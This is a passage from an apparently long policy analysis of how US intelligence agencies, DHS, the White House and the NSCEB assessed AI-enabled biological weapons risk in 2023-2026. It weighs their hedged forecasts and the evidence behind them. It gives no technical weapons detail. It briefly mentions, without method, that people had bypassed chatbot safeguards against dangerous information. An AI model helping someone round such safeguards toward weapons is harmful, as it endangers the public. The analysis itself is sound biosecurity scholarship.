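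The agencies' description of weapons that are hard to detect, attribute or treat changed in a more important way between 2023 and 2026 than the recurring sentence did. In 2023 they wrote that new technology "could" make such weapons possible. In 2026 they wrote, without a hedge, that states with chemical and biological programmes "are developing a range of capabilities" meant to make attacks harder to detect, treat or attribute. If this includes biology, they were now describing current work rather than a possibility. They didn't say whether AI played any part. As examples of the advanced technologies that state programmes were pursuing, they gave new industrial processes and sources of bioenergy, which might also help to create agents against people, crops or materials.

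The agencies also described motives for seeking biological weapons that don't depend on AI. In 2023 their leading concern about biological weapons was that poor preparation for COVID-19, along with false claims about American weapons laboratories, "may inspire some adversaries to consider" developing such weapons. By 2026 they judged that adversary states probably kept offensive programmes partly because those states believed that the United States and its allies had them too.

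In 2026 the agencies judged that the most likely terrorist attack in the United States, by contrast, "involves U.S.-based lone offenders" inspired by foreign groups. Their main example was the New Year's Day 2025 attack in New Orleans, which killed 15 people. They also cited a 16-year-old from Virginia who rammed a stolen vehicle into a police car and tried to stab the officer. Teenagers were behind a significant share of the plots in 2025.

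Lone attackers are also the people a chatbot would in theory help most. But combining the agencies' judgment about lone offenders with someone else's judgment about AI does not produce an intelligence warning. The attackers in these examples chose methods that needed no technical knowledge. Better instructions for laboratory work would help only the few who wanted to attempt it, and the agencies did not estimate how many there are.

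In 2024 the agencies wrote that terrorists "will maintain an interest" in chemical, biological and radioactive attacks. They added that extremists were circulating instructions "of varied credibility" online for toxic or radioactive weapons made from widely available materials. A capable AI system might help people overcome unreliable instructions, but the agencies didn't make that connection. They left terrorists' interest in such weapons out of the 2026 chapter on terrorism, possibly because terrorists had lost interest or because space was short.

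### The focus on the next year

In 2023 the agencies said their assessment covered the most direct and serious threats to the United States "during the next year". From 2024 on they wrote "primarily during the next year". In all four editions they added that some threats deserve attention now because early action may prevent something worse later.

When an edition omits a subject, readers can infer at most what analysts expected over the following twelve months. If analysts in March 2025 had believed that AI would make almost no difference to biological attacks for two years and a large difference after that, they could have left AI out of the biological passages, and the 2025 edition would still have been correct for the period it covered.

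AI also changes a lot in twelve months. Four weeks after the cut-off date for the 2025 edition, OpenAI released o3, the model that outperformed most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. To cover the full year ahead, analysts would have had to forecast upcoming AI releases. That differs from working out what a foreign government is doing, and the agencies may not have considered it their job.

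The agencies focus on the next year but sometimes look further ahead. In 2026 they projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. In 2025 they described a Chinese strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They evidently make long-range judgments when they think they have a basis for doing so. Missile programmes take years and require tests that satellites can often observe, whereas the agencies have nothing similar to count when someone asks a chatbot for help.

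The recurring sentence about biology gives no date. If it is a projection for the next year, the 2023 version applied until early 2024 and the latest applies until March 2027. But no event in those periods could have shown that new biological threats weren't possible, so the agencies could print the sentence three times without risk of being proved wrong.

### The testimony of 2026

Senior officials present the assessment to Congress each year, and their testimony is sometimes more specific than the document. In 2026 it was more specific about AI, but not about AI and biology. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, addressed the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March, and her prepared remarks appear in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). She repeated that AI could aid weapons design and spoke of "likely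 threats that could manifest on the battlefield", which suggests that she was thinking of conventional war. She also warned, without linking this to AI, that chemical and biological warfare capabilities were advancing and that the threat continued to grow.

Gabbard was more definite about AI's effect on hacking. She said that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", and explained that both attackers and defenders would use it to work faster and more effectively. She also cited an August 2025 case in which hackers used an AI tool to extort data from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. The agencies' public statements about AI and biological weapons in 2026 include no estimate of likelihood, no explanation of how AI would affect the threat, and no example of an incident.

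The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, gave a separate account to a House subcommittee. *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency Lt. Gen. James Adams, USMC* lists AI and biotechnology among the technologies that are "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict". In the section on biosecurity, Adams wrote that the risk of laboratory accidents or intentional releases of pathogens "may be increasing" because a growing number of laboratories do high-risk research on potential pandemic pathogens without proper oversight.

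This statement is more useful than the recurring sentence because it names a measurable cause. If badly supervised laboratories are the main problem, governments should inspect them, and chatbot filters won't help much. The two concerns could reinforce each other, since people who already work in a laboratory have the equipment and some of the skills that a novice lacks. But Adams didn't argue this in the passage, and he gave no figures for the rise in laboratories or in risk.

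### What the near silence shows

The agencies discuss AI and biological weapons in the same assessments but don't link the two. They may have looked for a link and found little to worry about in the coming year, but the omission alone doesn't show that they did.

The comparison with hacking is the best evidence for this. The agencies warned publicly about criminals using AI and accused named governments of keeping biological weapons capabilities, so they would have had an obvious place to mention any known case in which AI had seriously helped someone towards a biological weapon. They also described terrorism as dominated by individuals with simple weapons, which fits with a low near-term threat.

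But the agencies might keep a serious concern out of the public edition for good reason. A published example could reveal how they had learned of a plot. It could also lead other attackers to think the method was worth trying, which is a bigger worry with biological weapons than with extortion software, since hackers already know that AI is useful. In all four forewords the agencies offered policymakers more information in a classified setting, and in 2023 and 2024 they stated outright that the document was not exhaustive.

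A threat's omission from an assessment can be misleading. In the 2024 section on Russian space weapons, the agencies described jammers, lasers and missiles but didn't mention nuclear weapons in orbit. A year later they reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, and warned of "devastating consequences" for the world. They cited a satellite that Russia had launched in February 2022, two years before the 2024 edition. The agencies may not have understood the programme in 2024, or they may have been keeping it secret, but in either case a reader would have been wrong to take the omission as reassurance.

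The agencies may also not have known. In 2026 they admitted that dual-use technologies, as they spread, "challenge the [intelligence community's] ability to collect on and detect" new weapons work. This limitation is serious for biology, where a weapons programme can look much like vaccine research. It may be worse for AI, because the best evidence of what a chatbot can do for a novice comes from AI companies and outside testers, while intelligence agencies mostly study foreign governments and groups.

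How much a reader can infer when the public edition omits a subject depends on how often the agencies leave out threats they consider serious. Suppose that agencies that see little threat omit the subject 90% of the time, and that agencies that see a serious threat omit it 60% of the time, mostly for secrecy. A reader who started at even odds and found nothing in the document should then put the chance that the agencies saw little threat at 60%. If agencies that see a serious threat omit it only 10% of the time, the reader should put that chance at 90%. Nobody outside the government knows whether the real omission rate for serious threats is closer to 60% or 10%, and it may differ between biology and hacking.

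The comparison with hacking is probably some evidence that in March 2026 the agencies had no case of AI-assisted biological weapons work that they were both confident about and willing to publish. The lack of such a case is weak evidence of a low threat in the year ahead, and almost no evidence about 2028 or 2030. The omission in 2025 is even weaker evidence, because the layout explains most of it.

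In the main passages on biological weapons in their public assessments, the agencies made no projection about AI, so these passages don't support either people who warn of AI-enabled attacks or people who dismiss the idea. The agencies' views on the question would be in classified assessments, which Congress can read and the public can't. A declassified estimate would help, as would a single public sentence with a date and a term from the agencies' own likelihood scale. They used such a term in 2025, when they judged it "very likely" that Iran aimed to continue offensive biological research, without revealing how they knew.

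## The US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report and later executive branch statements

The intelligence agencies left out the link between AI and biological weapons, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote about it on President Biden's orders. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the department 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons" (Federal Register, 2023). Biden also asked the department which types of AI model might present such risks, and how the government should regulate or oversee them.

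In the order's passage on DNA synthesis, Biden wrote that AI's capabilities "could" substantially increase the risk that people would misuse synthetic genetic material. He gave no date or probability for this projection, and the evaluation he was ordering had not yet begun.

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report, and DHS (2024) announced its submission on 29 April 2024. At first only a fact sheet was public. The full 24-page report came out on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. The office concentrated on chemical and biological threats, partly because the Department of Energy was preparing a classified report on nuclear ones. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in FedScoop's *DHS official* that another reason was that much chemical and biological information is on the open internet, where AI models can absorb it, while nuclear research is often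 on closed networks.

### The findings on biology

According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), DHS found that publicly available AI models could already help scientists design new molecules and understand how proteins and toxins interact in the body. It also found that some chemical and biological models failed often, produced false information or relied on doubtful data. DHS expected further development to make these models more accurate, but Axios gives no date for that projection.

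The main warning was that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" through malign actors' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). This warning also gives no date. Its "may" applies only to the novel risks, and the wording presupposes the enhanced ability.

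On 1 July 2024, ten days after the report came out, Callahan told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". Axios, however, reported that DHS argued AI lowers the barrier to experiments for designing new molecules. These claims could both be true if AI had made design easier but not production. But someone who read only the report's warning could easily have thought that AI was already helping attackers.

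It is hard to tell which attackers DHS had in mind, because "malign actors" could mean anyone from a lone novice to a government laboratory. DHS mentioned "both non-state and state actors" when it recommended protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, against theft. According to an excerpt published by Good Morning America, DHS also wrote that gaps in the rules on biological and chemical security, combined with growing use of AI, "could increase the likelihood of both intentional and unintentional dangerous research outcomes". That warning, which also gives no date, would cover an accident in a well-run university laboratory.

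### Obstacles and timing

Callahan was more specific about timing in interviews. She told FedScoop in May 2024 that her office had tried to cover "present risk and near-term future risk". She said people were comparing ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that later models might be more like a graduate student. In her view, the help was still mostly limited to information on a screen. She said the risk of someone turning it into something physical was "probably the … three-to-five-year risk", and even then "it's still going to be hard though, hopefully".

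Three to five years from the interview is May 2027 to May 2029, so it is too early to say whether she was right. She was speaking off the cuff, so it would be a mistake to give her "probably" the numerical range that intelligence agencies assign to the word. On the podcast she said she wanted safeguards in place now rather than "in five years", when there would be more risk. That timing roughly matches the later end of her range.

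The student comparison became outdated sooner, because OpenAI released o3, which scored at expert level in virology, less than a year after the interview. But the comparison concerned only a chatbot's knowledge, and Callahan's main reassurance was about laboratory work. She told GZERO that physically creating these threats "remains hard" and that there were many steps between an idea and its execution.

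DHS suggested that biological laboratories consider assigning an official to protect the "digital-to-physical frontier", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The weaknesses DHS identified were largely legal and organisational. The United States had no overarching framework for overseeing AI research, responsibility was spread across agencies, and the existing rules on biological and chemical security had known limits. Callahan thought the scattered laws were partly an advantage, since several agencies could address the same problem with different powers.

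Several of the recommendations concern information rather than laboratory work. DHS proposed criteria for keeping some sensitive data, such as sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases on which AI could train. It also wanted the government to define "unacceptably dangerous responses" from language models. Although DHS considered the physical work the hard part, Callahan explained these recommendations as "pathway defeat", which means creating chances to stop an attacker at every stage, including the first. That makes sense, but filters on information only stop people who couldn't have got it elsewhere.

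Axios described DHS as arguing that open models will make it easier for bad actors to engineer pathogens. But Callahan told GZERO that open-source models weren't the focus of the report, and that she cared more about what data a model contained than about whether anyone could download it.

### What consultation can support

The evidence came mainly from conversations. Callahan said on the Washington AI Network podcast that her office talked to every major developer of large language models, and to foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. The Department of Energy and outside model evaluators also contributed. The office then shared its findings with the other federal agencies "pretty extensively and repeatedly".

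Consultation of this kind is a good way to learn what tools exist, what specialists worry about and how companies handle the problem, but it is a poor way to learn about uplift, because people can't report a difference that nobody has measured. Some of the companies and evaluators had presumably run tests, but DHS also found that the companies tested in different ways. Callahan said that some had hired chemists and biologists, while others relied on their usual safety teams. If so, the companies' answers to DHS weren't comparable, and a company might have given a reassuring answer only because it hadn't tested thoroughly.

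This problem affects the reassuring findings as much as the worrying ones. "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier" is a strong claim, but it most likely meant that nobody DHS spoke to knew of a case or a convincing test to the contrary. Developers had reasons to overstate or understate the risk, since they want customers to think their models are powerful and regulators to think they are safe. Repeated comments from other agencies also tend to push a text towards wording that nobody objects to, which might explain why "may" and "could" appear so often.

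According to Callahan, DHS recommended that the government give companies benchmarks and guidelines for their own testing rather than test private models itself.

### How worried the office head was

Callahan said several times that working on the report had made her less worried. "I am less worried now than I was before", she told the podcast, adding that her office had meant the report to be "clear eyed and not alarmist". In the GZERO interview, she called weapons of mass destruction a "low probability, but high impact" threat and said she was "more sanguine" after looking at AI in depth. She gave three reasons, the first of which could only be temporary: AI was at an early stage, so the government could act in time; the developers were cooperating; and making a weapon was still hard.

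Her office was at risk of termination while her staff were writing the report, and she said afterwards that the work had demonstrated the office's value. She therefore also had an institutional reason to make the threat sound large, but she did the opposite in public. This makes her account more believable, though she had reason to show that her office's approach was working.

### The Homeland Threat Assessments

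DHS also publishes a yearly Homeland Threat Assessment, written by its Office of Intelligence and Analysis. The 2025 edition came out on 2 October 2024 and covered threats "during the next fiscal year" (October 2024 to September 2025), according to the text in Small Wars Journal's *2025 Homeland Threat Assessment by the Department of Homeland Security* (2025).

This edition was more specific than the June report about who might attack. DHS judged that domestic extremists and criminals were the most likely to use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High*. This judgment compares possible attackers and doesn't imply that an attack is likely. It also covers all four kinds of weapon together, so a criminal with an industrial chemical would count as much as one with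 a virus.

The AI warnings that MeriTalk reported from the same assessment concerned other subjects. DHS expected hackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their tools, and foreign governments to use it for propaganda. It also expected terrorists and extremists to use AI for "operations, messaging, and recruitment", a phrase broad enough to include weapons research. DHS noted that people had already bypassed chatbot safeguards against giving out dangerous information, such as bomb-making instructions. It concluded from this that hospitals and financial firms might have trouble protecting personal data.

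The journalist Ken Klippenstein obtained a draft of the 2026 edition while it was still unreleased. His account, *Leaked Doc*, quotes DHS as expecting domestic extremists to remain the most active attackers and plotters in 2026, and as being especially concerned about mass-casualty attacks. It mentions neither AI nor biological weapons, but Klippenstein was writing about domestic terrorism and could have left out a paragraph on either.

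### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so in an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Because the order came so early and covered several of Biden's actions at once, it is weak evidence of what the new administration thought about AI and biology.

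Six months later, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration wrote that AI held enormous promise for biology but could also "create new pathways for malicious actors" to make dangerous pathogens and other biological molecules, as News From The States reported. This is much the same projection that Biden's officials had made. It uses "could" and gives no particular attacker, date or probability. The main difference is that it is about making pathogens, the step that Callahan had called hard, while DHS had written about attacks in general. That focus might reflect greater concern, or it might only serve to introduce the plan's proposals on DNA synthesis.

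Biden's order told agencies to make synthesis screening a condition of research funding, and suggested that a statement from the supplier could serve as proof. The Trump administration's proposals would keep that condition and add enforcement mechanisms, according to Hopkins in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, relaying a Washington Post story of August 2026, reported that about 30 people worked on biological security in a team that coordinated federal agencies at the end of Biden's term. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. It also broke up parts of DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats. A White House official replied that the administration's commitment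 was "clear and ongoing" and that Biden's policy had been limited. OpenAI had recently held several briefings on biological risks for the White House and about half a dozen agencies. A government with fewer specialists probably depends more on such briefings, as DHS depended on conversations with developers in 2024.

The change of administration therefore affected policy and staffing much more than the projection. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 restored some of the policy, with tasks similar to those in the order Trump had revoked. Its cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced AI models.

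The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes two other 2026 policies that deal directly with biology. In July the White House issued a policy to stop high-risk research in the life sciences. It applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous organism based on computational work, which would include an AI-generated design. It generally doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even the development of software that could design new organisms, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. The administration thus drew the line between computational and laboratory work, close to DHS's "digital-to-physical frontier". On 5 November the administration issued a policy on synthesis screening, about fifteen months after the deadline Trump had set for replacing Biden's version.

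Neither policy, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, includes an estimate of the likelihood or timing of an AI-assisted attack. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must now write the screening standards, comes closest to a technical judgment. It says that current screening tools could fail to detect new DNA sequences of concern designed by AI. Laboratories can test that claim, unlike a claim about "new pathways".

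The November policy requires everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. DHS considered domestic extremists and criminals the most likely users of such weapons, and they don't usually hold federal research grants. The policy will therefore affect them mainly if suppliers that want federally funded customers screen all their other customers too.

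## The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the defence authorisation act for 2022 and placed it in the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Four of the eleven commissioners are members of Congress, two from each chamber and two from each party. The other seven come from industry, universities, and the defence and intelligence agencies, and include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

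Congress asked the commission to review how new biotechnology would shape national defence. Only one of the ten subjects Congress listed was the threat from military uses of biotechnology; others included workforce training, data sharing and international standards. The commission's best-known judgment, that the United States must act within three years or risk falling behind, is about competition with China. Readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of attacks because the same report discusses engineered pathogens and Chinese drug manufacturing.

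### The interim report

NSCEB's *Interim Report* (December 2023) treated AI mainly as a research tool. The commissioners wrote that AI systems could already predict protein structures accurately, which helps drug developers. But they were still "exploring whether and how" such systems raised security concerns, and were examining whether new technologies might lower barriers to misuse or make bioweapons more likely.

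The commission came closest to giving a date when it warned that military uses of biotechnology could threaten American forces "in the not-too-distant future", but that warning doesn't mention AI. Its firmest projection of harm was about accidents, which it said "will inevitably occur" as people develop and use biotechnology.

By November 2023 the commission had consulted about 340 organisations, 174 of them companies or industry associations. Businesses are a good source on why new products are delayed, but they have much less reason to know what stops an attacker.

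### The white papers of January 2024

The commission's staff were much clearer about the threat a month later, in a series of short papers on "AIxBio", their term for AI combined with biotechnology. They noted that the commission had not necessarily adopted their views.

The NSCEB staff paper *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) concluded that "at this time" language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". It gave two reasons: the models offered no information beyond what was already on the internet, and laboratory work required hands-on training that a model couldn't provide. For the first reason, it cited a magazine article and a report from the research organisation RAND. It also divided the risk by type of tool and user.

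| User | Risk from language models | Risk from biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Novices may believe they know enough to make a weapon | None of concern, since amateurs probably can't use the tools |
| Expert | None of concern | More harmful pathogens, designs that evade screening, and a small chance of harmful designs by accident |

This division is useful, but the entry for experts who use language models is odd. The staff wrote that a chatbot could help an expert troubleshoot experiments and think of ways to develop or spread new pathogens or toxins. They listed both under "advantages" but found no risk of concern. Help with troubleshooting is also hard to reconcile with the claim that chatbots add nothing beyond what is on the internet. Both could be true if every tip is online, but picking out the right tip for a failed experiment is a large part of what an expert adviser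 does.

The reassurance applied only to the models of early 2024, and the staff wanted developers to consider safeguards before the models improved. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense judged, in the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), that language models "can now provide meaningful technical guidance" on engineering pathogens. The two statements were written thirty months apart, so both could have been right at the time.

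The staff also described a chatbot that could help amateurs program advanced design tools to produce risky protocols as "still far from a reality". In the same sentence, they reported that a company had already announced a chatbot for controlling a set of design tools, though only its own employees could use it. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) found that by spring 2026, AI systems able to write, run and correct code had opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. The staff had counted on the need for programming skill to keep amateurs out, but that barrier weakened within about two years. This doesn't show that an amateur can make anything dangerous with these tools, because they would still have to do the laboratory work.

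The NSCEB staff paper *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) said there was "very little quantitative study" of anyone's ability to create or use a harmful agent with AI's help. "None of concern" in the table therefore mostly meant that nobody had measured the risk.

The commission was more confident about progress in general. It wrote that AI in biotechnology was "on the verge of a breakthrough moment", and its *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024) called such a moment "likely in the near future". The breakthrough would be a model that made it faster and easier for industry experts to develop drugs, foods and industrial chemicals. The commission gave no date and didn't say whether the same model would help attackers.

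The staff's most useful proposal on this subject was a yearly intelligence assessment of future risks from AI and biotechnology. It would have been unclassified, with a secret annex if necessary, and supplied the public judgment missing from the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessments. The commission's eventual recommendation was broader and didn't mention AI. The commission asked Congress to give the agencies resources to understand how adversaries develop and use biotechnology.

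### The joint response of April 2024

On 9 April 2024, four organisations that work on biosecurity replied to the commission's interim report and its paper on policy options: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) praised most of the commission's work and did not directly dispute the staff's judgment that language models added little risk. Its objections were about which dangers should come first and when the government should step in.

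The commission had named wastewater monitoring and DNA synthesis screening as promising safeguards. But wastewater monitoring works only after a pathogen has begun to spread, and screening works only once someone orders DNA. Hopkins and colleagues wanted the government to act earlier by requiring developers to test highly capable AI models for pandemic-level dangers before release. They said it was unclear whether any federal agency had the power to audit a model or act on a bad result.

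The groups also thought the commission should rank the dangers. They gave priority to AI that makes it easier to bring back viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. The staff's papers had discussed "bioweapons" without separating local threats from pandemic ones. The groups argued that a narrow focus on pandemics would also leave the vast majority of AI work in biotechnology unobstructed.

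The sharpest disagreement was about competition. The staff wanted the government to compare American biotechnology with that of its rivals, so that it could set oversight without giving up any advantage. Hopkins and colleagues replied that such comparisons shouldn't be the main basis for oversight, which should aim first to protect the public from the worst outcomes.

The groups also pointed out that the staff's proposed national network of cloud laboratories would reduce the skill an experiment requires. They wanted checks on customers and samples, and logs of completed experiments, before the network expanded. Their objection undermines one of the staff's reasons for reassurance, the need for hands-on training, because that training matters less if a robot does the work.

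The joint response is limited as evidence because the groups gave no probabilities or dates and relied largely on their own expertise. Their strongest argument is that pandemic-level misuse, even if unlikely, could do so much more harm than other misuse that it deserves attention first.

### What the final report said about attacks

The commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025 with the unanimous support of its members. The report said that AI was already predicting protein structures to within the width of an atom and was "beginning to decipher" the patterns that govern living systems. It named AI-powered protein design as one reason security rules based on controlling access to known pathogens had to change.

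The commission described future attacks mostly as scenarios, asking readers to imagine an adversary engineering lethal pathogens that nobody could trace, or microbes that silently weaken bridges. It wrote that biotechnology "supercharged by AI" could give adversaries the tools for "quiet and unstoppable chaos", and that the "theoretical" capabilities of states and non-state groups "could be orders of magnitude more powerful" today than in the past. The commission gave no source for this last claim, which is an enormous one to make about a terrorist group, since it had just described a Soviet programme that made more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year.

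The commissioners gave no dates for these scenarios, though they did for the benefits of biotechnology. They estimated that most people in the world will have used a product of emerging biotechnology by 2030, that fewer people will die of heart disease by 2045, and that robots will be able to use microbes to mine the moon and Mars by the 2050s. They could presumably have estimated a date for an AI-assisted attack as well. They may have left it out because the full range of biological threats was outside their remit, or because they had no basis for an estimate.

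The commission's most important projection for attacks is in a passage about opportunities, where the commissioners wrote that people will "soon" be able to engineer biology as easily as they now use computers. If they are right, the skill barrier that most reassuring judgments in this field depend on will largely disappear, including for attackers. The commissioners didn't draw this conclusion, and they didn't say in their passages on bioweapons and preventing harm whether language models had become more dangerous since the white papers.

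### Whether the commission answered its critics

The commission partly answered the four groups on DNA synthesis. It reported that screening standards were still voluntary in February 2025 and that the government had taken 13 years to update its guidance. It suggested that Congress create a single body, probably in the Department of Commerce, to enforce screening, test equipment for weaknesses and take over other biosecurity rules now spread across agencies.

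The commission did not include the requested mandatory testing of AI models in any of its 49 recommendations. Its section on preventing harm doesn't rank pandemics above other dangers. It moved further from the groups on competition by presenting China's rapid progress as a reason to improve safety rules. It also kept the cloud laboratories and proposed at least five new ones.

One of the four groups, the Federation of American Scientists, endorsed the report anyway. Its *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) supports all the recommendations, mainly for their economic benefits. This doesn't show that the federation had changed its mind about testing models.

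By November 2026 the groups' main request was still unmet. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had passed no law giving the government broad powers over AI. The White House's new screening policy requires DNA suppliers and their customers to comply, but not necessarily the developers of AI models or design tools.

### "Faster now than even two years ago"

The commissioners wrote in the final report that a turning point for biotechnology was coming "faster now than even two years ago when the Commission began its work". The commission began its research in April 2023, but the commissioners didn't say what they had measured then or in 2025, and they cited no earlier forecast that had proved too slow.

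The nearby examples show that biology has changed a great deal over twenty years, but not that it sped up after April 2023. DeepMind released AlphaFold in 2021, and most of the fall in the cost of reading a human genome also came before 2023. A drug that the company Insilico Medicine announced in 2023 as the first fully AI-generated one is more recent, but one drug can't show a change of pace.

The commission's statements suggest that, if anything, the breakthrough was arriving more slowly than expected. Its staff thought in January 2024 that AI in biology was on the verge of a breakthrough. Fifteen months later, the commissioners wrote that biotechnology "has not yet reached its ChatGPT moment". The claim of acceleration may still be true, since AI models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025. To test it, the commission would have had to choose a measure in 2023, such as the time needed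 to design a working protein, and measure it again in 2025.

### The three-year judgment

The commission's firmest statement on timing is that the United States "must take swift action in the next three years". It wrote that the country would otherwise risk falling behind, "a setback from which we may never recover". The three years run from April 2025 to April 2028.

The commission set a deadline for action, and the loss of leadership could come later. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) turned this into a forecast that the United States would lose its lead within three years unless the government acted urgently. The commission was inconsistent about the country's current position. The chair and vice chair wrote that it was already "falling behind in key areas", while a later chapter says that it still has the global lead.

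The judgment relates to biological attacks only through defence. The commissioners argued that the best deterrent is to master biotechnology well enough to prevent, detect and respond to any biological event, so a country that fell behind might defend itself less well. But missing the deadline wouldn't make an attack by a lone offender with a chatbot any more likely.

### The evidence on China

The commission interviewed more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries and reviewed classified material. Interviews are a good way to learn why a factory is hard to finance or a regulator is slow, but a weaker basis for a deadline. The commission didn't report how many of these people thought the window was three years, or whether it had asked them.

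The published figures on China are stronger evidence. Chinese companies started 3% of the world's clinical drug trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023. Between 2010 and 2023, the American share of the most highly cited papers in synthetic biology fell from 45% to 7%, while the Chinese share rose from 13% to 60%. In a 2024 industry survey, 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies said they depended on Chinese contractors for at least some of their manufacturing.

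These numbers show that China has been catching up quickly and has overtaken the United States in some areas, but they don't show why 2028 would be a point of no return. If China's share of clinical trials kept growing at its average rate of about 2.5 percentage points a year, it would reach roughly 40% in 2028 and keep rising steadily afterward.

The commission's historical examples are also evidence against the idea that the United States might never recover. The commission says the country fell behind in military aviation before the First World War and caught up in time for the Second. It says the country later "all but lost" the ability to make the most advanced computer chips, then became a manufacturing hub again after Congress subsidised the industry in 2022. Delay did harm in both cases, but the harm wasn't permanent. Biotechnology could be different if American companies become so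 dependent on Chinese suppliers that they can't rebuild, and the 79% figure gives some support to that worry.

BioCentury noted that the commission finished its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars of university research funding and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff. If the United States has lost ground by 2028, it will be hard to separate the effect of ignoring the commission from that of these cuts.

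### The commission's later work and the 2028 deadline

The commission repeated its warning in NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026). In their letter, the chair and vice chair wrote that China was "moving faster than we expected", but they didn't shorten the three-year timeframe or mention biological attacks. According to the National Law Review's *NSCEB Assesses Future of U.S.-China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), the commission said a December 2025 staff paper offered "a new benchmark" of evidence for China's emerging lead. In autumn 2026, NSCEB was publishing on fertiliser supply, foreign investment and rare diseases.

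Some of the commission's claims about AI and biological threats can be tested. An uplift trial with a 2023 chatbot could test whether language models added anything in January 2024, and a similar trial could test whether amateurs were unable to use design tools. The scenarios in the final report can't be tested, because the commission wrote only that they "could" happen.

The three-year judgment is only partly testable because the commission never said how much action would be enough. In its July 2026 newsletter, NSCEB (2026) counted 26 enacted provisions that reflected its recommendations in full or in part. The commission's supporters can credit those laws if the United States leads in 2028, or say that Congress did too little if it doesn't.

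The result will also depend on the measure. China was already ahead on highly cited papers in synthetic biology before the window opened. The same newsletter listed a Reuters report of a survey in which the United States still led in biotechnology innovation and China clearly led in only two of six areas, clinical development and supply chains. A fair test would require choosing the measures now. The commission won't be there to run the test, because its legal authority expires on 31 December 2026, according to the September newsletter from NSCEB (2026), more than a year before the deadline it set.

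## The National Academies' 2025 assessment of what AI can design

In March 2025, a month before the biotechnology commission published its final report, the National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. A committee of scientists addressed a narrower question than the commission did, assessing what biological design tools could do at the time, mostly without predicting who would misuse them or when. Six months later, a laboratory result tested one of the report's main findings.

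### The committee and its evidence

The Department of Defense paid for the study. In June 2024, officials from the department and the White House told the committee that they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks, according to the National Academies. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design led the twelve-member committee. The other members' employers included universities, Microsoft, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, a government genome institute and a laboratory at Fort Detrick that studies dangerous viruses.

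Some members therefore worked for institutions that build or depend on design tools. They knew the tools well but also had reason to resist limits on research, and the committee warned against "unnecessarily restricting or hindering" it.

The committee reviewed published research and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. It used no classified information and didn't intend its report as a threat assessment. It found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of biological design tools, because most studies had looked at general chatbots, which were outside its remit. Its judgments therefore rest mainly on expert knowledge of biology and of the tools' training data, and they don't address whether a chatbot can help a novice. A week after publication, one member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biosecurity was "neither so dire nor so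 utopian".

### Toxins, modified pathogens and new viruses

Biological engineers usually work in a cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result. The committee found that AI helps most with ideas and design, and that somebody still has to do the building and testing. It then considered three tasks of increasing difficulty.

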